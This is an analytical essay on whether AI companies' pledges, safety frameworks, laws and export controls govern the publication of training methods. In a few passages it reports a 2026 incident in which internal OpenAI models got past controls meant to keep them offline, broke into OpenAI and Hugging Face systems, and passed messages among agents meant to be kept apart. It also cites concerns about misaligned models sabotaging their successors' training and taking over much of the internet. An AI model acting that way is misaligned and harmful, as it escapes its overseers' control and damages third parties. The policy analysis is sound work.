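When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said the largest, Claude 3 Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. People who believed in the pledge objected at once. They argued that either Opus was better than its competitors and Anthropic had advanced the frontier, or it wasn't and the marketing was misleading.

Some defenders replied that Opus had not meaningfully advanced the frontier. Apart from a test of graduate-level science questions, it did little better than the original GPT-4, and it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4 from late 2023. This reply fits the reported wording, because "meaningfully" would allow a small lead. But such a pledge would be hard to apply, as nobody had said how large a lead counts or on which tests. At least one critic decided over the following weeks that Opus had been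 a meaningful advance after all. The reply is also a weak defence of Anthropic's later conduct, since the company has since released models that are clearly among the best available.

Others denied that Anthropic had made any commitment. One of its safety researchers recalled studying the company's strategy before joining and never getting the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. The researcher described the strategy as more like thinking carefully about when to release models, and later attributed the rumour to an honest miscommunication made worse by retelling. Several employees told another critic in person that staying behind might have been a priority in practice for a while, but was never an explicit policy. Defenders also argued that the scaling policy allowed Anthropic to push the frontier as long as its safety measures kept up.

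The retelling theory explains why many people in AI safety believed in a pledge without being able to cite one. It doesn't explain as well why Moskovitz and Gwern, who both talked to Amodei themselves, came away with similar ideas. But neither has produced a written record, and Amodei may have described a plan to them without promising to stick to it. A commenter under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post about the Claude 3 launch, summed up the critics' evidence by writing that the commitment to Moskovitz existed "according to Dustin" and that nobody had quotes from the senior staff who had supposedly given others the same impression.

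Anthropic may have given investors a different impression. In a leaked pitch deck, it predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Critics doubted that a company could raise billions while telling investors that it would always sell the second-best product. Gwern saw no direct contradiction with the pledge, because a company can train the best model, keep it in-house, and release just enough to discourage competitors. That defence works only if the pledge covered launches alone.

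Mikhail Samin later criticized Anthropic at length on the Effective Altruism Forum. He reported that a second early investor, the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz, and that Anthropic's leaders had also made the promise to prospective employees. His main demand was that Anthropic say so openly if the policy had changed because circumstances had changed, and, if it hadn't, explain how its launches were compatible with it.

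That demand is reasonable even if Anthropic never made a commitment. People who cared about safety were more willing to work for Anthropic or support it if they believed it would not take the lead in AI capabilities. This belief was widespread enough that the company probably knew about it, and it could have corrected it in a paragraph.

Most likely, Amodei described a strategy of launching behind others in 2022, some listeners took it as a promise, and Anthropic dropped the strategy without announcing it. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether he used the word "commit" or anything like it.

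The pledge that Moskovitz described concerns product launches, while Anthropic's 2023 essay concerns publication. Under the pledge, Anthropic could have published a result like Chinchilla's every month, as long as its own products stayed behind the best on the market. Launching the most capable model in the world would still be consistent with the essay if Anthropic kept the training methods to itself. Critics who cite the essay against the launch of Claude 3 therefore have to rely on its purpose, since a launch can speed up progress just as a paper can.

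### OpenAI's Charter and its principles of 2026

OpenAI never suggested that it would stay behind the frontier. It argued in its 2018 Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over how artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects society. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI discussed publishing under the heading of cooperation. It said it was committed to providing public goods to help society on the path to AGI, which at the time included publishing most of its AI research. It expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing" over time, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

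This is a forecast, even though the whole list of principles follows the words "we commit". A company that commits to a principle containing an expectation has at most committed to expecting something. If OpenAI had gone on publishing all its research, its forecast would have been wrong, but it would have broken no promise. The commitment in that passage is to provide public goods, which favours openness, and with the forecast OpenAI gave advance warning that it would be less open.

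The Charter also contains a commitment to restraint. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Keeping this promise could well mean sharing training methods privately with that one project rather than publishing them.

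OpenAI's later behaviour fits the Charter's forecast that the company would publish less. For example, OpenAI announced o1 in 2024 without publishing the training method. But the Charter attributed the expected decline to safety and security, and a company with a profitable method would have kept it secret anyway.

The promise to share safety research has also become harder to separate from publishing methods. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. That information could be a safety warning or a training method.

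OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles on April 26, 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and does not mention publishing research. Altman wants to keep a few companies from controlling superintelligence, and he described democratization as giving everyone access to AI and making key decisions democratically. A developer can give people access to a chatbot without publishing its training methods.

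Altman did discuss releasing models. He called OpenAI's nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, a "misplaced worry", but said it had led to the company's strategy of deploying models step by step so that society can adapt. He also expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is again a forecast, and he did not say what would trigger such a period or what OpenAI would do with its research during it.

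Whether the new principles replace the Charter is unclear. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) treats them as an update and points out that the promise to stop competing with another project and assist it is gone. Altman didn't mention the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website two months later, in June. His silence about it is odd, because he promised that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

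As long as OpenAI leaves the Charter up without a notice that it no longer applies, readers are entitled to treat it as still in force. That matters a good deal for the promise to assist another project, but much less for publishing, because neither the Charter's 2018 sentence on publishing nor the 2026 principles oblige OpenAI to withhold a method.

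## What company safety frameworks say about research methods

The 2023 essay and the Charter are short statements of intent, and neither describes how the company decides what to publish. Safety frameworks are more detailed and also name the people who approve decisions. If a company had a working rule about publishing methods, its framework would be the natural place for it. Finding out whether such a rule exists requires checking what triggers a duty under each framework, which act the duty governs, who decides, and where, if anywhere, the framework mentions research methods.

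METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists features the frameworks share, such as conditions for halting development, schedules for testing, and oversight from inside and outside the company. But the details differ, and some of the differences affect how much of a company's research a framework covers. For example, a duty to stop developing a model covers more research than a duty not to launch one.

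### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, the ninth version in under three years. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a thorough rewrite. The company now promises some measures whatever its competitors do and only recommends the rest to the industry. It argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. On this view, the combined risk from all developers is what matters for society. Publishing a method directly affects that risk because it changes what other developers can build.

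Anthropic's main recurring duty under the policy is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain how Anthropic's models could contribute to a catastrophe, what they can do, what protections are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic decides it could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from automated research or from misalignment (when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend). Any internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own counts automatically. If Anthropic finds between reports that it has a much riskier internal model, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

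The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve each report and any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks other AI systems already pose ("marginal risk").

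Publishing a method could distort that argument. Suppose Anthropic published a training method, competitors used it to build more capable models, and Anthropic then cited those models as a reason its next model added little risk. The policy would require Anthropic to compare its capabilities with its competitors' and to explain what it had done to warn the public, but not to estimate how much its own papers had helped those competitors. A critic could still object that Anthropic defines marginal risk relative to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, and that a risk Anthropic helped create by publishing was avoidable.

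Of the policy's four capability thresholds, the one for automated research is most closely related to research methods. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It will also consider it crossed if AI capabilities start to advance at twice the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI. This second condition also requires that automation be a plausible cause and that the trend point towards still faster progress. The July revision clarified that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

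Anthropic's stated reason for this threshold is that automated research could speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers on its list develop very quickly. A good method that many developers adopt at once also speeds up progress, though usually by much less. But the threshold covers only acceleration by AI. If Anthropic's human researchers found a method that doubled the pace of the whole field, neither the discovery nor its publication would cross the threshold.

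The protections for this threshold also do not deal with the methods that automated researchers might find. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that nobody could cause a catastrophe by using its products, stealing its model weights or abusing an insider's access, and that the models themselves have not acquired dangerous goals. This case would not cover a competitor who learns a method by reading a paper. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. The logs would give it a good record of its new methods, but it would still have no rule about which of them to publish.

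### The commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on what other developers do. Two of them can require a delay.

The first commitment applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay "AI development and deployment" until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic must then do at least as well, and delay until it does. The third applies if a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match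 it, but need not delay.

Publishing a paper is neither development nor deployment in the ordinary sense of those words. So during a delay under the first commitment, Anthropic could publish its leading model's training methods without breaching the text. The paper would help competitors catch up, and once they had nearly done so, the duty to delay would lapse. Anthropic is unlikely to do this on purpose, because it would give away a very valuable lead. But a paper published for ordinary reasons, such as recruiting, would also shorten the time the commitment is meant to provide for safety work.

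The commitment's purpose leads to a different answer. The commitment makes sense only if a lead is worth using to reduce risk, and a company that takes this seriously should hold back papers that would shorten its lead. Anthropic's 2023 statement about capabilities research supports the same conclusion, though the policy does not mention that statement.

### Training methods as trade secrets

Anthropic's policy mentions training methods as something the company may leave out of its public reports. It lists four main grounds for redaction: legal obligations, intellectual property (including trade secrets and "training methodologies"), public safety and personal privacy. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

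The ground for redacting information affects how freely a company can publish it later. A company can give up a trade secret whenever it likes, because the secrecy protects only the company. Redaction for public safety covers information that people could exploit to cause harm. If Anthropic had put training methods under public safety, it would have found it hard to publish one later without explaining why the harm was no longer likely. Anthropic can still redact a particular method on safety grounds, but the policy does not require it to consider doing so.

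Anthropic's security plans have also mentioned research methods. In October 2024, it described protections it intended to adopt for more capable models, though it called the descriptions non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to limit employees' access to sensitive assets, including "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings that govern a training run), according to their role and clearance, and to monitor access to model weights and other valuable intellectual property. The security recommendations in version 3.4 are about the theft of weights and don't mention training techniques.

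Anthropic, however, used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them only to a group of at least 200 employees, because some risk-relevant information is too sensitive to circulate more widely.

### Whether "models and actions" could include a paper

The best textual argument for applying the policy to publication is that each Risk Report must cover the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions". Publishing a paper is an action, and the changelog at the end of the policy uses an equally broad word, "activities". Anthropic must also include any other considerations material to its analysis. It would be hard to argue that a paper's effects were immaterial if it had let three competitors reach a dangerous capability a year early.

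The surrounding text suggests a narrower reading, in which "actions" refers to how Anthropic trains, uses and protects its models. Right after mentioning actions, Anthropic defines the scope of a report by listing the models it covers, then requires evidence and protections for each one. According to the changelog, the July revision of this passage concerned timing. It allows a cut-off date of up to 30 days before publication so that the writers don't have to include last-minute changes.

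The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and could decide that a particular paper belongs in a Risk Report, but the policy does not require this. Even then, a Risk Report only describes risks as of a certain date, so a paper could circulate for months before Anthropic had to discuss it. The policy would not require anyone to approve the paper before its release.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

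Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

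Most duties under OpenAI's framework begin with what it calls a covered deployment. These include every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, agents that substantially raise the capability frontier (even if only staff use them), and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights. When OpenAI plans to release weights, its testers may fine-tune the model first (train it further for a particular task), because outsiders could do the same. So OpenAI already considers what others might build from something it gives away. Publishing a training method calls for the same kind of forecast, but a paper without a model is not a deployment, so the framework does not require OpenAI to make that forecast.

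The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides, but it has no such role for papers. It could still recommend a change to publication policy, because it may advise the leadership on longer-term risks.

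Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement when it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. At that level, the framework requires only stronger security. The Critical level means fully automated AI research. One sign would be a model that, for several months, produced new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI worries that such rapid progress could outpace its ability to find and reduce new risks. As in Anthropic's policy, the acceleration counts only if a model causes it.

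The framework's provision on marginal risk also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. But it doesn't have to check whether its own published research helped the other developer build the system. Like Tarnholt's pledge, the duty can weaken when a competitor advances, even if the company bound by it provided the method.

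In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had found that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. In September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still follows the three categories from 2025.

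The pause on training shows that a framework can affect research well before a launch. But the measures OpenAI announced alongside it, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, were about securing its research environments, monitoring models' written reasoning and improving alignment. Later that September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the trigger from deployment to training, but it still wouldn't cover a paper that explains how to do the training.

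In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. It defines the relevant risks as those from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of OpenAI's most advanced models. This definition would exclude harm from a dangerous model that a competitor built using OpenAI's published method, even if OpenAI had foreseen the harm.

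OpenAI's newer framework lists model weights, training data and customer data among the critical assets that the company protects. The list is not exhaustive, and controls on access to OpenAI's systems presumably protect training methods too.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company controls a model at three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

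At the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once staff begin to use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before allowing this use, the company tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. A public launch requires more tests, and for the most capable models OpenAI also brings in outside testers.

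During internal use, OpenAI watches especially for models that take data out of the company or send confidential information to unauthorised destinations. After release, it also looks for users who are distilling its models. If a model sent a training recipe to an outsider, OpenAI would presumably investigate it as a security failure, but a researcher would not need a review under this scheme to publish the same recipe in a conference paper. OpenAI may well check papers in some other way before publication, as large companies often do, but the safety process it has described publicly does not include such checks.

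The company has a procedure for publishing safety incidents. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose disclosing one, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. Since the group already settles one kind of dispute about publication, it could probably handle difficult cases about research methods too.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protections. Two of these levels concern AI research. A model reaches one if it substantially accelerates AI progress, and the other if it can automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. Google's internal governance bodies review the response. For the most advanced research capabilities, the company extended its safety reviews beyond public launches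 to include large-scale internal deployment. The framework's security recommendations mainly aim to prevent the theft of model weights.

If DeepMind's researchers made a finding like Chinchilla's now, the company's 2025 framework would apply to any sufficiently capable model they trained using that finding. The framework would not require a risk assessment of the paper, even though the paper is what would help other developers.

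Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as a major cyberattack or the spread of a biological weapon, and works back to what a model would contribute. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an outcome if it could not reduce the risk enough. It would not release a model that would give significant help without being enough on its own. It could release a model below that level with suitable protections. A leadership team decides after an internal review. OpenAI cited the framework as one influence on its own criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

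Meta had usually released the weights of its models, which it can't undo, so its framework is mainly about whether to release a model. Meta also published a long paper about training its Llama 3 models in 2024, when it released the largest of them. Under the framework, the decision to release a model would depend on what it could help an attacker do, and Meta could publish the training details alongside it without assessing them separately. A paper on cheaper training would rarely meet the test of uniquely enabling a catastrophe, since the reader would still have to train a dangerous model and someone would have to misuse it.

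| Framework | What triggers a duty | Act it governs | Who decides | Where methods come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Regular reporting dates; much riskier models; capability thresholds; some actions by competitors | Development and deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | Anthropic may redact them as intellectual property |
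| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A covered deployment; a High or Critical capability | Deployment; also development at the Critical level | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | Not named; OpenAI may redact disclosures to protect intellectual property |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Deployment of a model that the relevant laws cover | External deployment and some internal use | OpenAI, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Not named among critical assets |
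| OpenAI, stage reviews, 2026 | Moving a model to staff use or to release | Internal and external deployment | Internal safety review; a board committee oversees | Monitoring for leaks of confidential data |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A critical capability level | External deployment and some internal deployment | Google's internal governance bodies | Security levels are for model weights |
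| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | A model's contribution to a catastrophic outcome | Release; also development at the highest risk level | A leadership team | No separate assessment |

### Why the frameworks leave out a company's own papers

None of these frameworks requires a company to assess risk before publishing a method. They also do not guard methods carefully against theft, and their explicit protections mostly cover weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans name training techniques but were not binding, and OpenAI's general security controls protect methods mostly by implication.

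Still, the companies treat a method taken without permission very differently from one they publish. This makes commercial sense, because theft takes away the company's choice about whether to share the method. The difference matters less for safety, because a thief passes the method to one competitor or government, while a paper reaches all of them, including the government that might have stolen it. A company can choose not to publish dangerous methods, but only if someone checks for them before publication.

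The frameworks probably omit research methods partly because companies assess risk one model at a time. Testers measure what a model can do, compare the result with a threshold and choose safeguards to match. This process doesn't suit a paper, which has no capability level to measure and whose effect depends on who reads it.

A related reason is that evaluators can give a model thousands of tasks in biology or hacking, but they can't run such capability tests on a paper describing a training algorithm. Researchers can partly get around this by training models with and without the method and estimating its compute-equivalent gain, and they often need such comparisons for the paper anyway. But they can't test how the method will work in a competitor's much larger training run.

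Releasing weights creates a similar uncertainty, since nobody knows everything that users will do to a model once they have it. To address this, OpenAI tests modified versions and treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its newer framework also lets it use evidence other than model tests, including literature reviews and market analyses. OpenAI could use such evidence to judge who would benefit from a paper. This assessment would be rougher than a model evaluation, but that doesn't justify skipping it.

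The companies could also argue that a faster pace is not in itself a severe harm. Before tracking a capability, OpenAI requires a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a threat that did not exist without frontier AI. A paper on more efficient training would be unlikely to meet these criteria. But OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category because rapid acceleration could be hard to follow and impossible to undo. Since the company accepts that acceleration can be dangerous when a model causes it, it would need some other reason to ignore acceleration caused by its own papers.

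The best reason for not assessing papers is probably that most don't matter enough. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a few methods account for most of the progress, a full risk assessment of every paper would take a lot of work and find very little. It could also slow down safety research, which both companies say they want to share. This is a good argument for a quick check that catches the rare important method, but not for having no check, because those few methods can advance the frontier.

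### Keeping the model and publishing the lessons

A company's publications matter more if it stops releasing its best models. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believe that their strongest internal models are already too unsafe to release. If a company keeps such a model internal, criminals can't use it through a product, competitors can't distil it, and the company can monitor everything it does.

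But internal use also has risks. Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model to be greatest, for now, inside the major AI companies, where a model may be able to influence how its successors are trained and tested. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞, so withholding it from customers did not protect Hugging Face.

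Outsiders also know less about a model they can't use. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model within 30 days, which gives them some of the missing information. Competitors could learn from the analysis what is now possible, as they could from any demonstration, but it need not include instructions for building the model.

Publishing a training method could make a dangerous capability available to the public even if the company kept control of its own model. If Tarnholt had withheld its model because it was too good at cyberattacks, its paper could still have led a competitor to build a similar model and sell access to it or release the weights. The longer the paper's lead time, the more publication would have defeated the purpose of withholding the model.

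This objection doesn't apply to everything a company learns from an internal model. OpenAI reported that, in the July incident, agents that were supposed to be separate from one another had left messages on an internal server for software packages. Other developers can use that information to secure their own systems, and it is unlikely to help them train a more capable model. Outsiders depend even more on reports like this when they cannot study a model themselves. A harder case is OpenAI's disclosure that it used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The disclosure helps explain why research models need strict controls, but competitors can also learn from it that very large teams of agents are worth trying.

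The problem will probably grow as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's policy requires the company's next Risk Report to cover any internal model that works autonomously on a large scale, but it does not require the company to assess the training methods such a model discovers before publishing them. Keeping all of those methods secret would avoid helping competitors but would widen the company's lead over everyone else. Altman's principles for OpenAI count that kind of concentration as a danger too.

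## What joint commitments, laws and pacing proposals say about research methods

A company achieves little by withholding a method if a competitor publishes the same idea a month later. A joint commitment or a law could prevent that by binding several developers at once. But nearly all the duties in existing commitments and laws, as in the companies' own frameworks, concern models, and the provisions that address training methods tend to favour disclosure.

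### Voluntary commitments from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Those that mention particular models apply only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, report publicly on the capabilities of each important new model, and protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" by treating them as core intellectual property and limiting access to staff who needed it. They made no similar promise to protect training methods.

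Publishing a method would therefore neither trigger nor breach a duty under the 2023 text. It might even count in a company's favour, because the signatories agreed to set up or join a forum for safety standards, where they could also share information on advances in frontier capabilities. They presumably meant to warn each other and the government, but a company that told its rivals how it had reached a new capability could cite this passage in its defence.

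Sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". These thresholds apply to the risks of a signatory's own models, so a company that stopped work on a model for this reason could still publish the methods it had used to train it.

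One provision of the Seoul text weighs publication against risk. Signatories promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. A rule for research papers would need a similar test. But this exception only covers information that companies would otherwise be required to disclose, which doesn't include their training methods.

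President Trump and six AI companies signed a newer joint text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal (2026), in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, reports that the signatories are only "morally" bound, though federal legislation might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

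These descriptions suggest the accord covers how a company supervises its models, so publishing a paper would hardly trigger or breach its terms. However, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman wrote that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for the safety of their systems. Those could include a standard for publishing research, though Altman was arguing for a limit on models.

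### The European Union's code of practice

European rules deal with training methods more directly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing gives a developer a recognised way to show it meets its duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The Act requires developers to document the "training methodologies and techniques" behind a model and the reasons for their main design choices, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The office must keep trade secrets confidential. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing all or part of the documentation, which covers their training methods.

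The Act exempts developers from most of the documentation duty for a model if they release it under an open licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.

Signatories with models in that class must also follow the code's safety and security chapter, which requires them to assess and reduce severe risks from their models and to protect the models from theft. These duties do not cover a paper, unless perhaps it reveals how to defeat a model's safeguards. If a competitor trained a model with the published method and sold it in Europe, the competitor would be responsible for it.

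Published methods can still weaken the Act's threshold, because it measures compute. With Tarnholt's method, a developer could use about 0.7 × 10^25 operations to train a model that used to take 2 × 10^25, and the Act would no longer presume that the model is risky. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements", but it does not require developers to notify anyone of an improvement before publishing it.

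### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law defines deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a company that publishes a method but keeps the model to itself does not have to file a deployment report.

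The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most harm from papers too. It covers risks from a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, a phrase OpenAI also uses in its Frontier Governance Framework. It leaves out risks from information a model gives users if they could find much the same information publicly. Publishing dangerous information could therefore reduce the risks a developer has to count for its model, although this matters more for biology than for training methods.

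SB 53 could still make a promise about publication enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote into its framework that it would review training methods before publishing them, skipping the review would arguably break California law. Neither has done so. The law also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, so they can describe their risks without disclosing how they train their models.

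New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now closely resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would also have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, even if they took far less compute to train. Lawmakers had therefore considered capability passing between developers through a model's outputs, but they added no comparable provision for methods that spread through papers.

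In December 2026 the publication Transformer compared three federal proposals, none yet law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it would not affect a paper published without a model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act goes further and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator enforcing such a limit would have good reason to care about published methods, since they affect how fast capabilities grow at every developer that reads them.

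### Export controls and the exemption for published work

Export controls regulate knowledge as well as goods. The US Export Administration Regulations cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sharing such information with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so an engineer there may need a licence to explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague.

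However, the regulations do not apply to published technology. Information counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. A manuscript submitted to a journal also counts if the author intends the paper to be public once accepted. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily share and have not agreed to restrict.

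The Commerce Department followed the same approach when it extended export controls to AI models in January 2025. The rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but not weights that were already public. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a developer anywhere could narrow the controls by releasing a stronger open model. In May 2025 the department announced it would rescind the rule.

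Ordinary training methods for language models are probably not on the US control list. If the government added Tarnholt's method, the company would need a licence to send its notes to a laboratory in Beijing, and perhaps to brief a Chinese researcher on its own staff. But if it posted the same notes publicly on its website, the regulations would no longer apply, even though the laboratory could read them.

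China's commerce ministry proposed a similar exemption in October 2026. Its draft list would control exports of 23 AI technologies, but not technology already public through papers or open-source releases. DeepSeek's R1 recipe, public since January 2025, would presumably be exempt. The draft is less clear about new work. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might still need permission to release a controlled technology for the first time. If so, China would have some control over publication, whereas the US exclusion leaves the decision to the author.

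Governments have sensible reasons for exempting published work. A licence requirement can't take back what foreign laboratories have already downloaded, and researchers could not work normally if each conference talk needed approval. The United States also has a constitutional reason. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas. A law against publishing training methods would face a similar First Amendment challenge, but a company's voluntary promise not to publish would not.

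The US rules on encryption also show that a government can require notice instead of banning publication. A developer who publishes source code for non-standard encryption must tell the government where to find it. A similar requirement for important training methods would not stop them from spreading, but officials would at least learn that a compute threshold might need changing.

### Amodei's call to slow capability gains

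The pacing proposals of autumn 2026 address the speed of AI progress, so they come closer than most laws to the reason for restraining publication. Amodei proposes three steps and places the limits on progress in the second, in which companies in democracies coordinate. He mainly asks developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

He gives two reasons for asking now. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems in July had, in his view, acted like a fanatically devoted collective, and a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used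 it for alignment work.

Whether this covers publishing a paper depends on whose improvement counts. If each company only has to slow the improvement of its own models, Tarnholt could comply and still publish a method that speeds up everyone else. But if the companies are to limit the industry's overall rate of progress, as the second step suggests, any progress that results from a published method counts toward their shared limit. The second reading fits Amodei's reasoning better, because he wants to gain time for safety work, and there is less of it whenever any frontier developer advances faster. However, he does not ask for any restriction on publishing.

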